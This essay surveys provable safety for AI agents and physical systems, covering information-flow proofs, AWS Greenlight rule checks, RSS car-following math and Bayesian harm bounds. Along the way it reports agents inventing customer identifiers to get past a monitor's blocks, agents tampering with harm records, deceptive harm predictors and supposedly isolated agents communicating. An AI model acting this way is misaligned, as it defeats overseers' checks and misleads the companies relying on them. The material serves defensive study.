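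Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, the program that runs Garby and colleagues' agent is covered by their proofs. The proofs don't cover the code that contacts the language model over the network, and one theorem assumes that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities. Someone also has to label each tool's output correctly. If output from the tool that reads customer email were labelled as trusted, the theorem would still be true but would give the company no protection against hostile emails.

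A strict version of these rules would make many agents useless, so the language includes a command called `endorse`, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Suppose the refund agent sorts each email into one of four categories and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The company can endorse the category because an attacker can only choose among four fixed words, which is at most two bits of influence. Garby and colleagues prove that using `endorse` cannot cause a secret to leak. But endorsing the wrong data can let an attacker influence a payment, and the company cannot use a theorem to determine which data is safe to endorse.

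The researchers tested an agent called Randori on the same 16 banking tasks. Randori first practises its plan on made-up data, so it can correct mistakes before it reads anything untrusted. With its checks always on, it completed between 65% and 75% of the tasks, depending on the model, about as many as CaMeL completed with its policies off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. These two successes don't contradict the theorems, because Randori's plans may endorse data. When the researchers removed `endorse` and retested two of the models, none of 864 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 62.5% of the tasks with one model and 54.2% with the other.

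### Which rules need a judgement about meaning

Siu and colleagues' framework for agent security requires an action to have four properties. A monitor written in ordinary code can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Property | Question | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data isolation | Does information flow only where permissions allow? | Labels on the data and a list of permissions |
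| Source authorisation | Did the instruction come from an authenticated source? | Login records, and knowledge of which text the model was following |
| Task alignment | Is the agent pursuing a goal that the user authorised? | A judgement about what the user asked for |
| Action alignment | Does this particular action serve that goal? | A judgement about what the action is for |

Data isolation needs no judgement about meaning once the labels and permissions are right, and LLMbda's theorem is mostly about this property. Source authorisation is harder because, although code can check who sent an email, nobody can reliably tell which documents a model was following if it read ten before acting. Siu and colleagues describe the missing information with "oracle functions", idealised functions that would, for example, identify the text behind an action, but they don't claim that anyone can build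 perfect ones. CaMeL mostly avoids needing this oracle, because its planning model never reads untrusted text and so can't follow instructions in it.

The two alignment properties depend on what a tool call means, because the same call can serve the user or an attacker. A company can use another language model to tell the difference, but it then relies on a model whose behaviour nobody has proved.

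Siu and colleagues argue that a defence which doesn't verify all four properties cannot reliably distinguish attacks from legitimate actions. This is true, but a monitor can limit the damage without telling them apart. The refund limit, for example, is the same for honest and dishonest customers, so the monitor can enforce it without knowing which kind it is dealing with.

### Searching for a sequence of calls that breaks a rule

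In December 2025 Amazon introduced a service that checks an agent's tool calls against a company's rules within milliseconds. The check runs outside the agent because attackers can easily subvert the agent's own reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*. One of Amazon's example rules blocks any refund above $1,000. Taken literally, this rule allows any number of smaller refunds to the same customer.

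AWS Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, looks for such problems before the agent starts work. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the process. The agent starts with no access to any tool or network address, and the company decides what to allow. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to check for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. The company can see which past calls a rule would have blocked before accepting it. A monitor such as Strands Box enforces the approved rules while the agent works.

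Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* explains that the search covers combinations of tool calls. If Greenlight finds a combination that breaks a rule, it shows this to the company as a counterexample. Suppose the travel company's rule is that nobody may get back more than they paid, and the agent has one tool for refunds and another for changing flights. Changing a flight creates a new booking at the old price. A customer has paid £150, and the search finds this sequence:

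1. Refund £150 on the old booking.
2. Change the flight, which creates a new booking for £150.
3. Refund £150 on the new booking.

Each call looks acceptable alone, but together they pay the customer £300. The company could forbid changes to a booking it has already refunded, then run the search again.

The search doesn't have to try every amount separately, because one logical formula can cover them all. Finding no counterexample counts as a proof only if the search covered every combination the model allows. According to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, AWS vice-president Shawn Bice said it should be possible to check all of them "within a specified model". Computertrends reports that Bice also acknowledged that the proof applies only to the rules and system the company specified and modelled. If the travel company forgets to include a tool for issuing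 vouchers in its model, an agent could use that tool to pay customers twice and the theorem would still hold.

Greenlight uses a language model to draft rules from ordinary documents, and the model may misinterpret the documents. The logic can rule out misinterpretation only once a rule is in mathematical form. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a stronger claim when he introduced the service, saying that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation", according to ITWeb.

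Garman also said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps successfully. The figure is about 37% if errors are independent and a single one ruins the run. But Greenlight prevents only the errors that break a rule. If an agent books the wrong one of two permitted flights, the monitor will allow the booking.

Checking in advance can find many faults without searching every possible action. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that checks the fixed workflows some companies build around their models. It checked workflows with up to 5,000 steps in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. This method doesn't work for agents that plan as they go, so Greenlight also needs a monitor that checks each call.

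### What enforcement costs

The checks themselves seem to be fast. The calculation by Wu and colleagues takes less than a millisecond, while a language model usually needs seconds to choose its next action. But in a 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found overhead figures for only one, AgentSpec, which adds a few milliseconds per rule. None of the studies they reviewed measured how much longer a whole task takes. Designs like CaMeL and Randori also make extra calls to language models, which probably take far longer than the logical checks.

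The loss of usefulness can be much more serious. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study of agents on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written policies. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke a company's rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and within the rules. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the check. The monitor blocked many of these attempts too, but the agents kept inventing identifiers instead of finding a permitted way to finish.

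This result comes from one study of two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest rating for certainty, which means that further studies will probably produce quite different figures. A better model might respond to a refusal by asking the customer for the missing information. Still, designers of monitors should expect the problem the study found. An agent that can't do something the intended way may keep trying other ways, which tests the rules even when there is no attacker.

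Enforcement can also make an agent more useful. A system called Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted tool call instead of only refusing a forbidden one. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The evidence for perfect compliance has the same low rating, but the comparison suggests that much of any loss in task success depends on what happens after a refusal. A message naming the broken rule may help. In an AWS demonstration of Strands Box, an agent that tries to send a fourth message within ten minutes receives an error naming the rule, so it can wait.

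None of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared fully checks whether the identifiers an agent supplies are genuine. The travel company could avoid most of this problem by using the unforgeable references that Miller advocated. The agent would then never have to supply a booking number, and inventing one would have no effect.

### The refund agent behind a monitor

These designs let the company prove considerably more than its original limit. Suppose it gives the agent only a reference to the customer's own booking, keeps the limit of £200 per booking, and adds a limit of £5,000 on all refunds in one day. If somebody reviews the payments every week, the agent can pay out at most £35,000 before the review, even if an attacker controls the model completely. Information-flow labels can keep details from one traveller's file out of a reply to another. The company can also copy the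 refund amount from its payment record into each reply, so the agent doesn't have to write the figure.

A daily refund limit can also block legitimate refunds. If the limit is £5,000, an attacker who extracts that much in undeserved refunds each morning leaves nothing for honest customers in the afternoon. A higher limit makes this harder but increases the possible loss, and a proof can't determine where the company should set it.

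If the assumptions hold, refunds above £200 remain impossible, but undeserved refunds below £200 are as easy to get as before. A customer who falsely says that an £80 airport transfer never arrived still passes every check.

The company could refuse to pay until the transfer firm's system shows a cancellation. This replaces a judgement about the customer's honesty with a condition that code can check, and the liar would no longer get the £80. But a customer whose driver never turned up would not get it either, unless the transfer firm had recorded what happened.

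## Why does a proof about software not become a proof about the world?

The travel company can make refunds depend on the transfer firm's records, but no theorem about the agent's software can show that those records are accurate. Critics of proof at every layer consider this gap between software and the world the proposal's main weakness.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gave five reasons for his view that proofs would not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names it as one of the two most substantive critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach built on a world model, a specification and a verifier.

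Dickson starts with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, since a torn parachute or a defective transistor could still have destroyed the rover. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to programming and software errors. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson concludes that a proof covers a system of symbols, and that any guarantee about a physical machine applies only to a rough approximation of it over a short time.

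He also argues that proving a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money, so somebody would already have done it if such proofs were practical. Omohundro replies that the past is a poor guide, because AI will create much stronger adversaries and make proofs much easier to produce. This answers the objection well for software, but less well for drones. Even if proofs took no effort, an engineer would still need a model of wind, birds and ageing batteries to prove anything about a drone's flight.

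Dickson's second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 simulated minutes. Predicting whether a chatbot's reply will mislead someone looks even harder, because the developer cannot know who will read it.

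David Manheim, who works on AI risk, replies that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the one being made. Checking that a DNA synthesiser refuses to make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body, and the check can reject doubtful orders if some false alarms are acceptable. Manheim is right that such narrow properties are much easier to prove, but Dickson didn't invent the broader goal. Tegmark and Omohundro's virus example involves a proof that the design is safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope to keep the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence below a stated bound. A list of known pathogens also gives no protection against a new one designed by an AI.

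The difficulty arises even when a program's surroundings are all software. One commenter on Dickson's essay, an enthusiast for proof-carrying code, pointed out that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to specify that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. That would take an exact description of everything the program might touch, as well as of the program itself.

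Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state, which is Dickson's third objection. Google's scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. Its energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, so its distance x from the resting point always satisfies

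**|x| ≤ √(2E/k).**

An upper limit on the energy sets a permanent limit on the weight's movement, even if its starting position is unknown. Another commenter doubted that brains or neural networks allow such neat simplifications. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is probably hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still put provable constraints around it.

The spring also shows that the numbers in a physical proof come from approximations and measurements. One critic of Omohundro's trust in the laws of physics replied that engineers seldom start from those laws. They use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and fill the gaps with measurements. For example, engineers measure a tyre's grip on a wet road, for certain tyres on certain roads, rather than calculating it from quantum theory. A proof that relies on those measurements will leave out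 whatever they missed.

In his fourth objection, Dickson expected AI to get better at finding proofs, as it has, but not to transform modelling until it was far beyond human level, which would be too late. He reasoned that expert-level AI would only add more experts to problems that have already taken millions of hours of expert work. That seems too pessimistic, because thousands of tireless experts would be an enormous addition to most sciences. They would still have to wait for experiments, though, such as a year-long study of an infection.

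Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine matches the design. Anyone can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser's design, but they also need to know that the synthesiser in front of them has no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. He therefore expects such guarantees to require continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware would erase its secret keys when it detected tampering. That helps against somebody who opens the device later, but not against a fault that was there when it left the factory.

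### The proof of a safe following distance

Driving is a fairer test of the proposal than a virus because the physics of two cars on a straight road is simple. Manheim chose driving as his example of what proofs can do in the physical world. He relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that the driving-technology company Mobileye developed.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because testing was too slow. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, and the count would start again after every change to the planning software. They also accept that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it. RSS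 is therefore designed to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident. It gives a mathematical form to five common-sense rules, the simplest of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

Suppose a car drives at speed v behind a lead car with speed w. If the lead car brakes, the car behind takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b. The lead car brakes at a rate of at most B, which is greater than b. The smallest safe gap is

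**d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),**

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the lead car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it starts braking and 124.0 metres while braking. The lead car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe gap is about 83 metres.

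In the first part of the proof, the lead car slows down faster once the cars have the same speed, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and a starting gap larger than d leaves some room at the end. The second part is an induction over time, much like the refund proof. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond by braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is unsafe. By the first part, the cars cannot collide during this response. They cannot collide between responses either, because the gap has to become unsafe before they can touch.

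Computers can check such arguments. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove the absence of collisions, and carries the proof over to working Python code. It also derives monitors from the model to measure how well simulated cars agree with it.

### The same theorem on a wet road

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates:

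| Situation | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Lead car's braking (m/s²) | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 4 | 8 | 83 m |
| Wet road weakens the rear car's brakes | 3 | 8 | 125 m |
| Wet road weakens both cars' brakes | 3 | 6 | 106 m |
| Lead car stops dead | 4 | no limit | 139 m |

Suppose the rear car keeps its 83 metres, but the road is wet and it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. If everything else goes as badly as the model allows, it hits the stationary lead car at about 57 km/h. If the road is dry but the lead car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the rear car hits it at about 76 km/h. The theorem is still true in both cases, because it applies only to a rear car that brakes at 4 or more behind a lead car that brakes at 8 or less.

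A cautious designer could assume that any lead car may stop dead, but then the roads would carry far fewer cars. With cars five metres long, a lane moving at this speed carries about 1,200 cars an hour with gaps of 83 metres and about 750 with gaps of 139. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values, and to allow different ones for rain, ice and snow. A proof cannot settle how much traffic a country should give up to allow for fallen trees. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines the use of RSS on real roads and finds that varying conditions make it hard to guarantee safety while still letting the car drive normally.

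### Does RSS protect pedestrians?

Manheim first wrote that cars following RSS would provably have accidents only if their sensors were wrong, as long as the other cars obeyed the rules. A critic called this an obvious falsehood, because the car might misjudge a slippery road or misread the road's layout, and the rules didn't seem to mention pedestrians.

Manheim replied that the original paper does cover pedestrians. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing in a residential street may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and will then slow down at the same rate, travelling at most 50 centimetres. A car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the person. But a child running after a ball wouldn't stop within that distance.

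In another example, a pedestrian waits at a red light, and under RSS the approaching car may assume that they will stay on the pavement. At 50 km/h, with the response time and brakes from the earlier example, the car needs about 31 metres to stop. If the pedestrian runs out 20 metres ahead, the car hits them but is not responsible under RSS.

The critic objected that the paper essentially assumes that pedestrians follow RSS too, which they don't. Manheim then changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents in his claim and listed exceptions, including people who jump out in front of the car. He argued that nobody can ask for more, because human drivers can't avoid every such collision either. He added that a machine would have to control everybody to guarantee that no harm ever happened around it.

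Manheim's revised claim is much easier to defend, but the proof doesn't show how often these cars will hit children, which is what a parent wants to know when deciding whether they should drive past a school. Even fault is harder to define than it looks in the equations. Another commenter asked who causes the crash when a car slides on oil from an overturned lorry, or on ice that the city should have cleared.

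### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, but a real car gets them from cameras and other sensors, usually with the help of neural networks. Manheim's plan has three parts: a verified kernel, simple code that stops the driving AI from breaking the RSS rules, and ordinary engineering estimates of how often the sensors fail. One reader doubted that the simple code would work, expecting it either to block so much that the car couldn't drive well or to permit actions that nobody could prove safe.

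The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected to the treatment of sensors. Engineers can estimate how often a brake fails because they know what a brake failure is. A perception system also encounters things its designers never considered, such as a new kind of scooter or, for a car trained in Europe, a kangaroo. To act cautiously, the system must first detect that an object is unfamiliar. Methods for doing this depend on how the network represents what its sensors record, so they fail if it represents a kangaroo and a parked bicycle the same way. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that a representation preserves all such differences. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because the proof would need a perfect measure of the gaps in the system's knowledge.

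Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions". Researchers would state every assumption and measure progress by how far they can shrink the list. Manheim agreed and renamed his essay accordingly. Dietterich also warned that budget cuts and staff turnover can gradually make a system less safe after it goes into use.

His conclusion is too strong for some properties. The refund check doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar kind of email, and RSS doesn't have to predict why a lead car brakes. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the general method. The true set of safe situations is unknown, but if a controller keeps to a smaller set that lies wholly inside it, mistakes about the boundary make the controller less useful but not less safe. Somebody still has to show that the smaller set lies inside the true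 one, and for a crowded street this brings back the problem of the unfamiliar object. This is harder still when the surroundings include minds. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could describe human psychology broadly enough to be certain of covering all real behaviour.

### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

Dickson understood advocates of the approach to be promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that they need only a known upper bound on the failure rate, and that the specification can itself allow some probability of harm. Such a bound can account for the possibility that the world model is wrong.

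Suppose harm has probability at most e according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most d. Harm can happen while the model is right, which has probability at most e, or while it is wrong, which has probability at most d. Therefore

**probability of harm ≤ e + d.**

If a car's model gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash on each journey, but one journey in a thousand includes conditions outside the model, the upper bound on the chance of a crash is 0.001000001 per journey. Making the one-in-a-billion figure a thousand times smaller would hardly change that bound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about catastrophes in general, arguing that a risk estimate is suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is much larger than the estimated risk. Its test case is the set of risk calculations for the Large Hadron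 Collider, a particle accelerator.

The bound is pessimistic, because most drives on wet roads end safely. If a wrong model led to a crash only 1% of the time, d would contribute 0.00001 instead of 0.001. But justifying the 1% requires knowing what happens in situations the model leaves out.

The same value of d can also describe very different dangers. Suppose a million cars each have a one-in-a-million chance of having a wrong model. If the errors come from separate local surprises, about one car is affected. If all the cars share one model of braking, there is a one-in-a-million chance that every car's model is wrong at once. The average number of affected cars is the same, but the second case could be a national disaster. Neither calculation applies to an attacker who pours oil on the road because he knows the model assumes good grip.

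### Estimating d by counting

When errors are common and easy to check, a company can measure d. The travel company could phone 1,000 customers whose records show a completed transfer. If 20 of them say credibly that no driver came, about 2% of such records are wrong. If none do, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

By the same arithmetic, showing with 95% confidence that an assumption about cars fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. The proof was meant to avoid testing on that scale. But some assumptions are easier to check than crash rates. A fleet could record every time the car ahead brakes harder than an assumed limit of 8 m/s², and each case would count as evidence even if nobody was hurt.

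Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate their sensing system, because at least two independent subsystems detect each object. If each subsystem fails once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that one subsystem fails no more than once in 32,000 hours takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. But thick fog could impair both subsystems together, in which case multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate how often both fail.

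*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* suggests a more modest use of probability. The car selects a range of road conditions, such as dry or icy, and uses the worst values in that range. The remaining uncertainty is the chance that the real road lies outside the range. This defines d clearly for one assumption, and engineers can see which data to collect.

Simulation does not remove the need for such data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly. A new version of the program, once in a hundred million cases, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model their confusion, even though it passed every earlier test. The value of d therefore depends on what the AI does. An AI that searches a model for good plans may find the places where the model is wrong.

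### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to use data to calculate a bound on the probability that an action will cause harm. Their guardrail considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a starting weight, or prior, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the observations. The guardrail then calculates how likely the action is to cause harm under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

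The definition of "plausible" follows from a limit on how far the true theory's weight can fall. Let p be the true theory's prior weight, and choose a small probability δ. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its weight never rises on average, so the chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp.

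The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. If α is less than δp, the true theory stays in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that at all times

**true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in any theory kept.**

Suppose a car is deciding whether an 83-metre gap is enough, and it has three theories about the road:

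| Theory | Current weight | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.01% |
| Wet | 9% | 2% |
| Icy | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is about 0.7%. If every theory had a prior of at least 10% and the designers choose δ = 5%, α must be below 0.5%. All three theories then stay in the set, and the bound is 50%, so the car should fall back. With α = 5%, the guardrail would drop the icy theory and the bound would be only 2%, but δ would have to exceed 50%, which would make the guarantee nearly worthless.

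If the guardrail permits only actions whose bound is at most C, the probability of any harm over n actions is at most nC + δ. Here nC corresponds to e, and δ is one component of d. The other component is the chance that no theory in the collection is true, which the theorem assumes is zero. If none of the car's theories includes kangaroos, watching the road for longer will not necessarily add one that does.

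Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, tries to collect rewards, and dies if a reward goes above a threshold. It doesn't know which of 1,024 possible rules sets the rewards, but the true rule is always among them, so this is a best case for the method. A guarantee with δ = 5% would need α below about 0.005%, and with α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to one, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as one that used the weighted average. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of killing the agent, which were the most important ones to catch.

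The researchers also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts harm itself, and another predicts harm as recorded. The two agree as long as the recording works, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. A cautious guardrail can keep both theories, and if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt. The researchers leave open several problems, including how to calculate the weights for realistic collections of theories and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network that estimates those weights.

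### What later work adds

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different way for such a guardrail to fail. A neural network trained to predict harm might develop goals of its own and deliberately underestimate harm. They propose to train it on a fixed set of data, without ever rewarding it for what happens after it gives an answer. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training, and let K be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove that

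**probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ K × R.**

If R were one in a billion and K were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would need many coordinated errors and training does not directly favour them, but they have not measured either number for a real system. The theorem also defines danger by the best predictions possible from the available data, which may differ from the truth. The researchers state that it does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data or establish whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. Their result could therefore reduce the risk of a deceptive predictor without solving the kangaroo problem.

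Experiments with today's language models suggest that d can be large. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the consequences of an agent's actions in office software and simulated households. The models could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many dangerous actions. For example, if 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time. Predictions of danger also became much less reliable further into the future, where a world model would be most useful.

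Zhao and colleagues then let the predictions block actions. In the office tasks, this raised the safety scores of all four models they tested. GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score rose from 64 to 75 out of 100, but its task-completion score fell from 86 to 77. The agents used about six times as much text per task on average. In the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash and fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

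Some of the improvement remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so a better safety score is not good evidence that the world model was right. The agents may have become more careful after any warning. When the researchers instead verified the predicted effect of each action in a sandbox, the agents still broke safety rules later in the task.

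## Do guarantees survive when agents deal with other agents?

Suppose the travel company adds a second agent that issues vouchers. Its payment check allows at most £200 of vouchers per booking, and the proof is the same as for refunds. A customer whose tour fell through gets £200 back from the refund agent, then complains to the voucher agent and gets a £200 voucher. If v(b) is the total value of vouchers on booking b, the two proofs establish

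**r(b) ≤ 200 and v(b) ≤ 200.**

Together, the two theorems guarantee only that r(b) + v(b) ≤ 400, but the company wanted to give away at most £200 in total. Both theorems are true and neither check has a bug, but nobody had stated the company's limit as a property of the two agents together. Joining separate parts into one system is called composition. *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies* notes that attackers have exploited interactions between individually secure parts in web browsers, network protocols and operating systems.

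The simplest repair is to give each agent a limit of £100. The agents then don't need to communicate, but a customer owed a £150 refund can't get it. A shared ledger that records t(b) = r(b) + v(b) avoids this problem. Either check pays x only if x > 0 and t(b) + x ≤ 200, and adds x to the ledger in the same indivisible step. The induction from the original refund proof then works for t(b), whichever agent acts.

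The ledger also enlarges the trusted computing base, because the proof now depends on the ledger's database, the code that stops both agents from using an entry at the same time, and the logins that keep everyone else out. If the network link to the ledger fails, both agents have to stop paying, so an attacker who can't steal money might still block legitimate refunds. The original problem also returns if another department builds a third agent that pays customers without using the ledger.

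Proofs about separate agents also assume that the agents affect each other only through known channels. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated.

### How joining two secure agents can create a leak

The refund limit still holds when another agent joins the system, but some security properties don't. One is noninterference, which Garby and colleagues proved for their agent language. It means that secret inputs can't affect what an outsider sees. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two systems that each have a form of this property can produce a system that lacks it.

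Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, define this form as a requirement on every possible run of the system. If some secret inputs are added or removed, it must be possible to adjust the secret outputs so that the result is another possible run with the same public events. An outsider who sees only the public events therefore can't rule out any pattern of secret inputs.

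Suppose the travel company's agent receives e confidential complaints in a day. It also exchanges m encrypted messages with a transfer firm's agent, and each agent sends some dummy messages to hide how busy it is. At midnight, each agent publishes whether it handled an odd or an even number of confidential messages. Taken alone, either agent is secure, because it might have sent one dummy more or fewer, so its published result is compatible with any number of secret inputs. Once the agents exchange messages only with each other, the results look like this:

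| Complaints (e) | Messages exchanged (m) | Travel agent handles | Transfer agent handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 (even) | 5 (odd) |
| 4 | 5 | 9 (odd) | 5 (odd) |
| 4 | 6 | 10 (even) | 6 (even) |

The travel agent's count is e + m and the transfer agent's is m, so the published results differ exactly when e is odd. Sending another dummy no longer helps, because it changes both counts. Comparing the results still reveals whether e is odd even if the agents toss coins to decide whether to send a last dummy, which makes each result completely random on its own.

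The refund limit survives composition because it is a claim about each run separately. Any run of the joined system includes an ordinary run of the refund agent, and the limit holds in all of those. Noninterference is a claim about the whole set of runs, because it requires that for each run there are others that look the same from outside. Connecting two agents removes some runs, because one agent must receive exactly what the other sends, and the removed runs may be the ones that hid the secret. Zakinthinos and Lee explain that this is why Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's general principle for composing proofs doesn't apply to such properties.

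Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback, meaning that an agent's outputs can't return to influence its inputs. If the transfer agent sent its dummies to a third firm instead, the dummies would again hide the number of complaints. But agents that negotiate or work together nearly always have feedback.

Another solution is to require more of each part. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a stronger property, restrictiveness, that systems keep when they are connected, but some harmless systems don't have it. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, argue that such properties can demand too much of each part, and that designers should consider how the parts are connected.

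The problem also affects practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that the condition these tools enforce can fail when two secure programs run side by side. Like the theorem of Garby and colleagues, this condition makes an exception for programs that never finish. Suppose a program prints "done" unless a secret makes it run forever. An outsider who sees no output may not have waited long enough. But if a second program takes turns with the first and prints a number after each turn, the outsider can see that the first program has had plenty of time to finish.

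### Contracts that state what each agent assumes

An assume-guarantee contract states what an agent needs from the agents around it. The contract has an assumption A about the others and a guarantee G that the agent keeps as long as A holds. To join two agents, someone has to prove that each one's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption:

**G₁ ⇒ A₂ and G₂ ⇒ A₁.**

Two agents can rely on each other's promises *not* to do something, even though the reasoning looks circular. Suppose each agent guarantees that it won't make an invalid payment as long as the other hasn't made one. Whichever agent made the first invalid payment would break its guarantee, because the other hadn't made one yet. The reasoning fails for promises that something *will* happen. If one agent promises to send the money once it has the tickets, and the other promises to send the tickets once it has the money, both can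 keep their promises forever by doing nothing.

Contracts require the other party to keep its guarantee. The travel company can prove that its own voucher agent does so, because it has the code. Its refund agent may also assume that the transfer firm's agent reports a cancellation only when the driver's log shows one. The company can't inspect that agent, so it needs other evidence for the assumption, because the contract guarantees nothing if the assumption is false.

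### Protocols that stay secure in any surroundings

Cryptographers usually assume instead that the other party may cheat. Even then, a protocol that is secure on its own can fail when someone combines it with another protocol.

Suppose two transfer firms' agents bid for a contract with the travel company, and the lower bid wins. Each agent first sends a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a bid in a locked box, and opens it after the deadline. In one standard scheme, a bid of m pounds becomes

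**C = gᵐ × hᶻ,**

where z is a random number that the bidder keeps secret, and g and h are public elements of a finite number system. C reveals nothing about m, and a bidder can't open it to show a different bid without solving a problem that experts believe is infeasible.

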